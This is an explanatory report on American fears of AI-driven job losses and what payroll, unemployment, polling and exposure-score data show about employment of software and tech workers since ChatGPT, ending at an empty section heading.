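# Public fear of AI job losses and the evidence on employment in the tech sector

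## What counts as a job lost to AI, and why look at tech workers first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs that write text and computer code reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Most Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and economists have been searching employment records for signs that it has begun to. Much of this research focuses on software workers, who adopted the new tools early and use them heavily. "Tech jobs lost to AI" can refer to several quantities, and one can fall while another rises, so the results are hard to interpret without distinguishing between them.

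### Tech companies and tech jobs

The tech sector consists of companies whose business is software, computing or online services, and its workforce includes their recruiters, accountants, salespeople and lawyers. Tech occupations are jobs such as software developer or database administrator in any industry, so a programmer at a bank has a tech occupation but works outside the tech sector.

Many software developers, like the bank programmer, work outside the tech industry. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Computer systems design firms, which are largely contractors that build and upgrade other organizations' systems, employed 29% of them, and software publishers another 10%. Finance and insurance employed 11%, and manufacturing 8%. Layoffs at a famous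 tech company may therefore involve few developers, and banks and carmakers can stop hiring developers without anyone reporting it as tech news.

Analysts often use the government's "information" sector as a stand-in for tech, which can mislead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information* profile groups software publishing, web search and data processing with film, sound recording, broadcasting, telecommunications and traditional publishing. The sector had 2.73 million jobs in October 2026. It excludes computer systems design, which the Bureau's *Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* profile places in the same sector as law firms, accountants and veterinary practices. Computer systems design had about 2.58 million jobs in 2025, including self-employed people, according to *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's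 FRED database. The "information" figure therefore reflects job losses at film studios but not at software contractors.

One way around this is to count workers by occupation instead of industry. In the Federal Reserve study *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) define coders as workers in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of US employment in 2022. The group includes developers, programmers and database administrators, as well as physicists and statistical assistants, but not IT project managers. Roughly a third of coders worked in computer systems design, and more than half worked in industries where coders made up less than a tenth of employees.

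Crane and Soto had to decide whether software developers fit this definition, because O\*NET, the government database of tasks and skills they relied on, has no programming score for developers. When they estimated one from the listed tasks, such as designing software and meeting clients, it came out low. They included developers anyway, based on how developers describe their own duties. That was surely right, but the choice matters because developers make up more than a third of the group.

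### How a job disappears, and which records catch it

Displacement is a fall in demand for people to do certain work. Layoffs are its most visible form, but it can also happen when a developer resigns and the manager doesn't hire a replacement, or when a growing company that would once have hired ten junior employees hires four. In the last case, nobody loses a job, because the other six jobs are never created. AI can also make a whole product obsolete. If customers of a firm that sells website templates start generating their own sites, the firm shrinks, and its office manager may be laid off even though AI couldn't do the office manager's work.

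Human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for example, junior positions have made up a smaller share of technical hiring as AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) have spread through the company, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer junior hires, and layoff counts would not include the change in either case.

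Employers can shrink their workforce by not replacing people who leave. Economists call every departure from an employer a separation, whether the person was laid off, resigned or retired. In September 2026, the information sector had about 99,000 separations and about 99,000 hires, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary count. If employers in the sector had hired no one that month, it would have lost 3.6% of its jobs without any extra layoffs.

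Each source of data catches some of this and misses the rest.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey (the Current Population Survey) | People's own accounts of their occupation, employer and job search | Detail on small occupations; the intended occupation of a graduate who has never had a job |
| Employer survey (Current Employment Statistics) | Jobs on payrolls, by industry | Occupation and age; the self-employed |
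| Private payroll records, such as those of the processor ADP | Employees at client firms, by occupation and age | Firms that use another processor; in a fixed sample of firms, any that open or close |
| Online job postings | Advertised vacancies | Positions that no one advertises; whether anyone was hired |
| Layoff announcements | Cuts that companies make public, with the reason they give | Quiet cuts and unfilled vacancies; whether the reason is true |
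| Legal layoff notices | Large layoffs and closures at employers with 100 or more workers | Small layoffs and all hiring that does not happen |

The household survey calls for particular caution because so much public research relies on it. Between March 2023 and March 2024, it showed total employment growing 0.3%, while the employer survey showed 1.2%. Crane and Soto use the employer total, which the government checks against comprehensive administrative records, and multiply it by each occupation's share of employment in the household survey. They warn that without this correction, many occupations would show a false slowdown after the pandemic, which is also when ChatGPT appeared.

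Unemployment rates by occupation can also miss young people looking for their first job. The household survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their previous job, so a computer science graduate who has never worked and can't find a developer job does not raise the unemployment rate for developers. The graduate may also go back to university and drop out of the unemployment figures. For its March 2026 study of labor market impacts, Anthropic therefore looked at unemployment rates and also counted how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job each month.

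These records don't include jobs that were never created, so economists can only infer those losses by estimating how many people would have been employed without AI. This estimate, called a counterfactual, usually comes from a comparison group. Suppose a city has 1,000 programmers and 1,000 accountants in 2022, and four years later has 1,080 programmers and 1,200 accountants. Programming jobs have grown by 8%, but they have declined by 10% relative to accounting, because there would be 1,200 programmers if the two jobs had grown at the same rate. If the city had instead ended with 900 programmers and 1,000 accountants, the relative decline would also be 10%, but 100 programming jobs would be gone. A headline that gives only the relative figure doesn't distinguish between these two cases. And if a new tax law caused the boom in accounting, the 10% relative decline would be due to higher demand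 for accountants rather than any change in programming.

### Scoring exposure to AI

Another reason accountants would be a poor comparison group is that AI may be changing their work too. To choose better comparison groups, researchers score occupations by AI exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or is observed doing. The tasks come from O\*NET, which lists nearly 19,000 pairs of an occupation and a task its workers do.

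The most widely used exposure score rests on judgment. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do that alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. The ratings came from GPT-4, itself a language model, whose training data ended in September 2021 and so included almost nothing about the tools it was assessing. The 0.5 weight is also a convention, and no data can settle which weight is correct. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi built their own index and varied that weight. Their calibrated index counted fewer workers as exposed than the 2023 scores did when the weight was 0.5, but more when they gave no credit for software that does not yet exist.

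Other scores are based on how people use AI. Anthropic's version, "observed exposure", counts a task only if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and Claude's logs contain enough work-related use of it. Tasks Claude does on its own get full weight, and tasks a person does with Claude get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

For example, a hypothetical programmer might spend 50% of the week writing code (rated 1), 30% drafting specifications that need software tied to a client's records (rated 0.5) and 20% installing equipment on site (rated 0). With the same time weights, the judged score is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. If the logs show Claude writing such code unaided but never drafting the specifications, the observed score is 0.50.

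The gap between judged scores and observed coverage is often large. For computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic gives a judged score of 94% and observed coverage of 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed coverage of any occupation, at 75%. Some of the gap reflects law and habit more than ability. For example, authorizing drug refills is rated fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, yet Anthropic has not seen Claude do it. Anthropic's logs also don't cover what people do with other AI products, so low use of Claude is weak evidence that an occupation is safe.

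The two approaches agree only partly. Crane and Soto compared the most exposed fifth of US employment on the 2023 ratings with the most exposed fifth on an earlier set of Claude usage data, and found that only about half the workers in one group were also in the other. This is a problem for research that relies on these scores, because changing the index may change which workers count as exposed. Coders, however, rank high on both measures. The 2023 ratings put 99.5% of them in the top fifth and the usage data 98.2%, compared with 17 to 18% of everyone else. Crane and Soto chose to study coders partly because of the usage data, so the ratings are better evidence that coders are exposed.

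Mouchel and colleagues insist that exposure is distinct from displacement, so a high exposure score is not a forecast of job losses. A tool that doubles a programmer's speed could lead an employer to want fewer programmers or more.

### Why software comes first

The strongest reason to start with software is that so much early AI use was for software tasks. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched about a million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to O\*NET tasks. Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, while the corresponding occupations made up 3.4% of the US workforce. The sample left out business customers, and a question about code may come from a student or a hobbyist, so the figure measures interest in using AI for these tasks and only loosely reflects how professionals use it.

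Claude's users also lean towards code. Crane and Soto cite a study of ChatGPT's consumer plans in which programming accounted for only 4.2% of prompts. Claude data alone would therefore be weak evidence for looking at tech workers first, but Crane and Soto also cite survey evidence that computer and mathematical workers use generative AI at a higher rate than any other occupational group. Among firms, SIEPR finds that adoption is concentrated in technology companies and in information-heavy sectors such as finance.

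Crane and Soto conclude that if generative AI substantially affects the job market, the effects should appear among coders first. Starting with coders is reasonable, but it has limits. Customer service representatives come second in Anthropic's ranking and would also be a sensible group to study. A fall in coding jobs would not necessarily extend to other office work, because programmers can run code to see whether it works, while few lawyers or managers can test their work so quickly. Crane and Soto also acknowledge that a study of coders would miss losses elsewhere if coders use AI to automate the rest of a business. Billing jobs, for example, could disappear while demand for coders held steady or grew.

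AI coding tools have changed a great deal over the period these studies cover. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, suggested the next lines or a whole function as a programmer typed. From November 2022, people could describe a problem to ChatGPT in plain English and paste the resulting code into their own work. Coding agents arrived in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex in May. They read a project's files, edit them, run tests and try again when the tests fail. The Decoder reported that coding was still the top use of Anthropic's chatbot in February 2026, at 35%, but was moving towards Claude Code. By Wilmers and colleagues' count, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked by August 2026. By the end of that year, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or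 more. Crane and Soto date the arrival of AI to November 2022, when most managers probably first noticed it. Agents came more than two years later, so employment figures for 2023 and 2024 can reflect the effects of code completion and chat, but not of agents.

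## What do people fear about AI and jobs?

About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs, but only about three in ten workers are concerned that it will take their own. Both shares have grown since 2025. The figures vary widely between polls, largely because pollsters ask different questions.

### Jobs in the country as a whole

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Most (71%) expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected not much difference and 14% were not sure.

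Gallup and Bentley University ask about the next ten years and get a higher figure than Pew. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of adults think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over that period, up from 73% in 2025. The gap is surprising because Pew's longer period leaves more time for jobs to disappear. Pew's "not sure" option may explain part of the gap. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs.

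In May, CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,064 adults about AI's effect on jobs without specifying a time frame. Respondents had to choose an increase, a decrease or no effect. While 65% chose a decrease, 18% chose an increase, more than three times the share in Pew's survey. In March, Fox News asked registered voters about the next five years and let them answer that it was too soon to say. O'Brien and Sanders (2026) report in *‘I don’t need help’* that about a third gave that answer and about six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

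None of these questions specifies how many jobs would be lost or what the loss is measured against. Someone who expects 2% fewer jobs in 2046 gives Pew the same answer as someone who expects 50% fewer. Someone who thinks employment will grow, but more slowly than it would have without AI, could reasonably answer either way.

Changes in answers to the same question over time are therefore more informative than differences between polls. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) cautions that long, comparable series on AI are rare, but the short ones all rose in 2026. The steepest rise is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March. In that poll, 70% expected AI to decrease job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. The Gallup-Bentley figure has risen less than it seems, because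 it was 75% before dipping in 2025.

### One's own job

The polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults around New Year 2026 how concerned they were about "AI taking your job in 2026." *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 23% were very or somewhat concerned. But 28% of the sample had answered that they do not work. Among the remaining respondents, the share who were concerned was 32% (23.1 divided by 71.9).

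Quinnipiac asked 800 employed adults whether they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. Of these, 30% were concerned (10% very and 20% somewhat), up from 21% in April 2025. Verasight's results, recalculated for workers only, are similar at 10% and 22%, even though Verasight asked about a single year and Quinnipiac set no time limit. If respondents were estimating a risk, the one-year question should have produced much less concern. They seem to be reporting a general unease that has little to do with the time frame.

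Far fewer workers are pessimistic when asked how likely job loss is. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 18% of the 23,717 US employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. People can worry about something they consider unlikely, so this figure is closer to a forecast than measures of concern are. The share has risen slowly. Gallup recorded 13% in 2019 and 14% in 2023, and O'Brien and Sanders give 15% for 2025.

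Answers to another Gallup question, about whether workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, have changed more. The share who worry was between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021 and reached 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. It was 27% in 2026, up seven points in a year, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

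Some polls ask about jobs in the respondent's household or family as well as the respondent's own. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of 4,531 adults surveyed in June by Reuters and the pollster Ipsos worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work. In May, YouGov (2026) asked for The Economist about jobs that respondents and their families depend on, and 51% were very or somewhat worried. Because these questions cover other people's jobs, retired people can also report being worried.

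| Pollster | Whose jobs | Time horizon | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley | The country's | 10 years | AI will reduce the number | 79% of adults |
| Pew Research Center | The country's | 20 years | Fewer jobs | 71% of adults |
| Quinnipiac University | People's in general | None | Fewer opportunities | 70% of adults |
| CBS News | The country's | None | Decrease | 65% of adults |
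| Reuters and Ipsos | The household's | None | Worried | 53% of adults |
| YouGov | Those the family depends on | None | Very or somewhat worried | 51% of adults |
| Verasight | One's own | The year 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 32% of those who work |
| Quinnipiac University | One's own | None | Very or somewhat concerned | 30% of workers |
| Gallup (Saad) | One's own | None | Worried it could become obsolete | 27% of workers |
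| Gallup (Kemp) | One's own | 5 years | Very or somewhat likely to go | 18% of employees |

People are more likely to fear for jobs in the country than for their own, even when one poll asks workers about both and sets no time limit on either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities, while 30% of workers were concerned about their own job. The gap is also older than ChatGPT. The Verge Today describes a Quartz survey in which 90% of respondents thought automation would take up to half of all jobs within five years and 91% saw no risk to their own.

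Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggests that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out. Some of them are probably too optimistic, but expecting a tougher market is compatible with thinking your own job is safe. If AI eliminated 5% of jobs, 95% of workers would be right to think theirs was safe. And if employers adjust mainly by hiring less, people who already have jobs can keep them while job seekers find fewer openings.

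### Young adults have become more pessimistic

The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce jobs has risen quickly. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that this share rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026 among Pew's respondents aged 18 to 29, and from 58% to 63% among those 65 and older. Gallup and Bentley found an increase from 62% to 75% among 18- to 29-year-olds in one year, while the share expecting AI to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of adults born from 1997 onward expected fewer opportunities, the highest share of any generation.

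The CBS News poll is an exception. Only 57% of its respondents under 30 expected a decrease, the lowest share of any age group, and CBS News suggests that this may be because younger people are more familiar with AI. That explanation is doubtful because, in Quinnipiac's poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. YouGov's own poll for The Economist, taken the same month, also conflicts with the CBS result, since 60% of respondents under 30 were worried about jobs their family relies on. The CBS figure is weak evidence against three other polls because it comes from about 415 young people in an online panel that anyone can join, whereas Pew and Gallup recruit their panels by random sampling.

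### Are the most exposed workers the most afraid?

*Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) combined Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026 with Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure ratings. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear displacement, and the difference began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. In most waves, only 3% to 4% of all workers thought it very likely that they would lose their job to technology within five years. The share was usually more than twice as high among people who used AI at least several times a week as among less frequent users.

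Fear is also higher among employees whose organizations have adopted AI. Kemp reports that 23% of them think they will probably lose their job to AI or automation within five years. They make up 41% of the sample, and the overall figure is 18%, so the figure for everyone else must be about 15%. In finance and insurance, the share who expect this is nearly a third, according to the trade site People Managing People, which cites the same survey.

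Some of workers' fear probably reflects distrust of management. Makridis found that people who strongly agreed that they felt respected at work, or that their employer cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven percentage points less likely to fear displacement. The polls also capture worries about machines that don't run on language models. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch said he pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. Gallup's five-year question explicitly covers robots and other new technology as well as AI.

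The evidence on software developers is weaker because the big surveys of them are open to anyone who wants to take part. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) includes the organizers' summary of one survey of 7,258 developers and their warning that people who already use and care about AI were more likely to respond. Respondents ranked job displacement as the top risk of AI, according to CyberMaterial (2026), even though 74% agreed that AI tools were integral to their work and 64% felt more productive. This seems to conflict with an earlier survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* reports that developers did not see AI as a threat to their jobs. Opinion may have changed as the tools improved, but a developer can also rank displacement as the biggest risk AI poses to the profession and still feel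 personally safe, as most other workers do.

The workers who are most afraid may not be the ones most at risk. The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* (2026) reports another analysis of Gallup's February survey. Tech workers who used AI at least monthly had an estimated 6% chance of having been laid off, compared with 18% for those who used it less. Frequent users are more fearful, yet they seem to have kept their jobs more often. This doesn't show that using AI protects workers, because the estimate is based on only 660 laid-off people across all industries, and struggling companies may be slow to buy AI tools.

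### The public and economists on the same question

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts and the public for the same long list of economic forecasts, so the answers can be compared fairly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which took part in the study, the respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

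The median respondent in every group, including the public, expected labor force participation (the share of adults who are working or looking for work) to fall only slightly by 2030, about as much as population changes alone would cause. The public's forecast on this measure was hardly more pessimistic than that of economists.

That is hard to reconcile with polls in which 70% or more expect fewer jobs, but the questions differ. Someone who loses a job and looks for another still counts as participating in the labor force. Pew and Gallup also ask about periods that extend well beyond 2030. Karger and colleagues asked for a number, while the pollsters asked only whether jobs would increase or decrease, so many people who tell Pew they expect fewer jobs may expect only a modest loss.

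Economists are also concerned about the longer run. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* (2026) reports that they expect labor force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.2% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and to 55.0% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, the middle 80% of forecasts ranged from 45.5% to 61.0%. Karger and colleagues trace the disagreement among experts mainly to what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less to how soon it will arrive. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press report saying that most economists see little disruption so far but have begun to take seriously that it could come soon.

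### What people do about it

Students have reacted most visibly. Enrollment in computer and information science at four-year colleges fell 12.4% in fall 2026, while total college enrollment barely changed and health majors grew 6.2%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Computer science enrollment at these colleges had already fallen 8.1% a year earlier, which Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* calls the largest one-year fall for any major since at least 2020. Over the two years, enrollment fell by about a fifth. Of the computer science students who entered college in fall 2024, 85.0% were still enrolled the following fall, the lowest rate among the ten largest fields, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026).

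Fear of AI is a plausible cause. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the decline to uncertainty about AI. Pierfrancesco Mei of Goldman Sachs also thinks students are steering away from the careers AI threatens most, according to jedishrfu's repost of the *Forbes Daily Newsletter* (2026). Mei points out that majors leading to low-risk occupations grew by about 3%. But those occupations also had strong recent job growth, so students may have chosen those majors for the job prospects rather than to avoid AI.

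Enrollment records do not include students' reasons, so the drop may have causes other than fear of AI. Fortune (2026) notes that job postings for software developers were falling at the same time, and students could respond to a weak job market without any view about AI. Some students have moved to related subjects. Colleges are opening AI majors, and officials at Berkeley told TechSpot that data science and combined engineering degrees may be attracting some of the students who would have chosen computer science. Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%* cites a survey by the job site Handshake in which 64% of pessimistic computer science majors named generative AI as a factor. This is direct evidence of fear, but it covers only pessimistic students who chose the major anyway.

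Whatever the cause, smaller classes will make later employment data harder to interpret. If fewer graduates look for developer jobs around 2029, fewer young people will work as developers, even if employers want to hire just as many.

Some workers have left their careers without being laid off. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) collects cases from The Guardian and Canada's Globe and Mail, including a software engineer who joined a police department. The engineer left because AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding, and corporate work no longer felt secure. Nobody knows how common such moves are. In a FlexJobs survey of more than 3,000 white-collar professionals, over 60% said they would consider a skilled trade for stability, though they may not switch.

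The effects on people who stay in their jobs are better documented, because Gallup surveys the same workers repeatedly. Makridis compared workers' answers when they thought they might lose their job to technology with their answers at other times. When they were afraid, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower, their burnout was 0.18 higher, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. These differences are modest, and they don't show which came first, since a bad year at work could make someone both less engaged and more fearful.

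Fear has also led many people to want government action. In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce as AI develops, Ortutay and Sanders report, with majorities in both parties. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults think the government is doing too little to regulate AI. Two-thirds of CBS News's respondents doubted that government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately, and those who doubted it were especially likely to expect job losses.

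The public and experts disagree more about remedies than about forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favor targeted help such as retraining. The public supports that too, along with a job guarantee and a universal basic income, which would pay everyone regularly whether or not they work.

### Which of these fears can present data test?

Researchers can use payroll data, job postings and counts of new hires to test the fears that AI has already cut software jobs and that young people can no longer get started in the field. Both fears concern events since late 2022. AI's effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened to the tech sector in those years.

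Verasight asked about the worry of losing one's job to AI during 2026, which can also nearly be checked because the year is almost over. Layoff and unemployment figures can rule out that anything close to a third of workers lost their jobs. They are much less useful for counting job losses caused by AI, because identifying the cause usually depends on what the employer says.

Current evidence can partly test the answers to Gallup's five-year question. The 18% who said in February 2026 that they expected to lose their job were thinking about the period to early 2031, and an employment trend that starts now in the most exposed occupations would be an early sign of whether they are right. Pew's respondents were thinking about 2046. If employment has held up so far, that is little evidence against their fears, because coding agents came into wide use only in 2025 and many companies are still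 working out how to use them. Even in 2046, the answer will depend on whether "fewer jobs" meant fewer than in 2026 or fewer than there would have been without AI.

Some fears concern how AI's gains will be shared and what work will be like, rather than the number of jobs. In YouGov's May poll, 64% of adults thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. They could be right even if employment never falls, so testing their view would require data on wages and profits. The engineer who joined the police left partly because the job had become dull, which employment statistics don't measure.

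## Has employment of software and tech workers fallen?

US tech companies employ fewer people than they did in early 2023. The number of coders in the whole economy has grown since ChatGPT appeared, but at only about a fifth of its earlier pace. Both can be true because so many coders work outside the tech sector.

### Jobs at tech companies

The information sector, as the government defines it, lost 119,000 jobs, or 4.2%, in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) shows that employment there is back at its 2015 level. The losses may be easing. The sector lost about 1,000 jobs in October and added about 1,000 in November, when employers overall cut 6,000, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

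Tech companies account for less than half of the information sector's job losses over the year. Telecommunications lost 35,000 jobs, film and sound recording 20,000, and broadcasting 15,000. Computing infrastructure, which includes data processing and web hosting, lost 26,000 (5.4%). Publishing lost 24,000, but the monthly figures don't separate software publishers from newspapers. Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026) relies on a loss of 23,000 information jobs in August, but that figure includes cuts by broadcasters. The government has since revised it to 21,000.

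Computer systems design, the contractor industry that employs about a third of coders, has shrunk less. It had 2.35 million payroll jobs in October 2026, 1.1% fewer than a year earlier. The blogger Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, dates the industry's peak to March 2023, at 2.48 million. It has lost about 5% of its jobs since then but is still larger than before the pandemic. Payroll counts exclude freelancers, so a laid-off contractor who starts freelancing shows up as a lost job despite still writing software for a living.

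The slowdown looks more dramatic compared with the earlier growth. The first three columns below come from Crane and Soto, and the last comes from the October 2026 payroll figures.

| Employment growth per year | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT | Year to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Information sector | 1.2% | 2.4% | −2.8% | −4.2% |
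| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% | −1.1% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% | Not published separately |

Employment at software publishers went from growing by a tenth every year to barely growing at all. Crane and Soto compared growth before and after 2020 across many industries and found that those that grew fast before the pandemic generally grew fast afterwards too, but less so. The industries that employ many coders fit this pattern almost exactly, and their employment is about where one would expect it to be after a burst of pandemic over-hiring. The sector's slowdown is therefore weak evidence that AI is displacing workers.

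### Unemployment in computer occupations

Unemployment in computer occupations used to be well below the rate for all workers, but much of that gap has closed. The rate for computer and mathematical occupations was 1.9% in 2022 and 2.1% in 2023, compared with 3.6% for all workers in both years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed persons by occupation and sex*. The bureau reported a rate of 3.1% for these occupations in March 2025 and 3.9% in March 2026, when the rate for all workers was 4.3%.

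The March figures also suggest that fewer people were working in these occupations. If 267,000 unemployed people made up 3.9% of the group, about 6.6 million others had jobs. The same calculation for March 2025 gives 6.9 million. Because the published rates are rounded, the fall could be from about 130,000 to 530,000. The government also updates its population estimates every January, which makes the two months harder to compare.

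Monthly unemployment figures for such a small group are volatile, because the survey covers about 60,000 households and only about 4% of the labor force is in a computer or mathematical occupation. CompTIA, which sells IT training and certification and analyzes the government's data every month, put unemployment in tech occupations at 3.3% in December 2025. It had been 4% in November, according to CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring as employers navigate uncertainty*. By July 2026 it was 2.8%, according to CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), a Chinese trade site's report on CompTIA's analysis. CompTIA's list of occupations may not match the government's group, so we can't safely conclude that unemployment fell by a full point after March. The rise since 2022 is more credible because it appears in annual averages as well as in later months.

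CompTIA's releases also show that employment at tech companies and employment in tech occupations often move in different directions. By its count, tech companies employ about 5.3 million people in all kinds of jobs, while 6.6 million people work in tech occupations across all industries. In July 2026, tech companies added about 3,700 jobs while tech occupations lost 26,000. CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026) reports the reverse for August, and *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) reports a similar split in the latest data. CompTIA has a commercial interest in making tech careers look attractive, but its finding that other industries are hiring tech workers fits the payroll figures.

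### Programmers and developers

Some of the most alarming statistics about software work concern "computer programmers", an official job category that began shrinking long before ChatGPT. "Software developers", a much larger category, grew quickly over the same period. Officially, programmers write code, while developers design software and work out what clients need, but few software teams divide the work so clearly.

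Census Bureau staff assign people to an occupation using the job title and duties they write on a survey form, and generally classify people who call themselves software engineers as developers. To see how much programmers and developers differ, Crane and Soto trained a statistical model to sort the descriptions of duties. It classified 73% of programmers' descriptions as programming, compared with 28% of developers'. The developers' share was still among the highest of any occupation, even though the model did not count vague phrases such as "develop software" as programming. The sample included only 22 programmers and 101 developers.

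If a company changes its programmers' title to software engineer, the number of programmers can fall and the number of developers rise without any change in the work. In 2022, programmers made up 0.29% of US employment and developers 1.37%, so growth of about 4% among developers would offset a 20% fall among programmers. Developer employment was still growing as of June 2026, according to the magazine Human Resources Director.

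Comparing developer counts from different surveys can also create a false decline. The 2022 share works out to about 2.2 million people, while the government's occupational profile gives 1.7 million for 2025. The first number comes from what people say about their own work, and the second uses a different classification and different data, so the gap doesn't mean that half a million developers lost their jobs.

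### How Crane and Soto isolate coders from their industries

Counting all coders together avoids the problem of job titles. Crane and Soto included occupations where O\*NET rates the importance of programming above 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, and added software developers by hand. They tracked the group's total employment month by month.

Before ChatGPT, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year, while private employment as a whole grew by 1.3%. Afterwards, coder employment growth slowed by 3.9 percentage points to about 1% a year. Growth fell from about 6% to roughly zero in industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, and from 3.9% to 1.9% in other industries.

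Some of this slowdown could simply reflect a bad few years for the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had kept pace with their colleagues in each industry:

expected coder growth = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of all coders in the previous month × growth in the industry's other jobs)

Suppose there are only two industries, with 60% of coders working for software contractors and 40% for banks. The table shows two possible years.

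| | A bad year for contractors | A good year for both |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in contractors' other jobs | −5% | +5% |
| Growth in banks' other jobs | +4% | +2% |
| Expected coder growth | 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 4 = −1.4% | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = +3.8% |
| Actual coder growth | −1.4% | +0.8% |
| Difference | 0 | −3.0 points |

Coders lose jobs in the bad year only because their industries do badly. In the good year, the number of coders grows, but three percentage points more slowly than the number of their colleagues. The calculation removes the effect of industry slumps because a slump lowers both the expected and actual figures.

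This works only if a slump affects all of an industry's occupations equally. A software company short of money might stop building new products but keep its support staff. Employment of coders would then fall relative to that of support staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Crane and Soto consider the assumption of equal effects a reasonable approximation but did not formally test it.

They tested the method on older cases, using Census data from 1980 to 2012. The number of bank tellers was roughly flat over that period, but the method shows teller employment falling far behind employment in the rest of banking, as one would expect after the spread of cash machines. It attributes most of the decline in sewing machine operators to the decline of the textile industry as a whole. Employment of data entry workers also fell behind that of their colleagues, possibly because employers moved that work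 abroad. The method would presumably detect offshoring of coding jobs in the same way, so a shortfall among coders doesn't by itself point to AI.

### Growth three points slower

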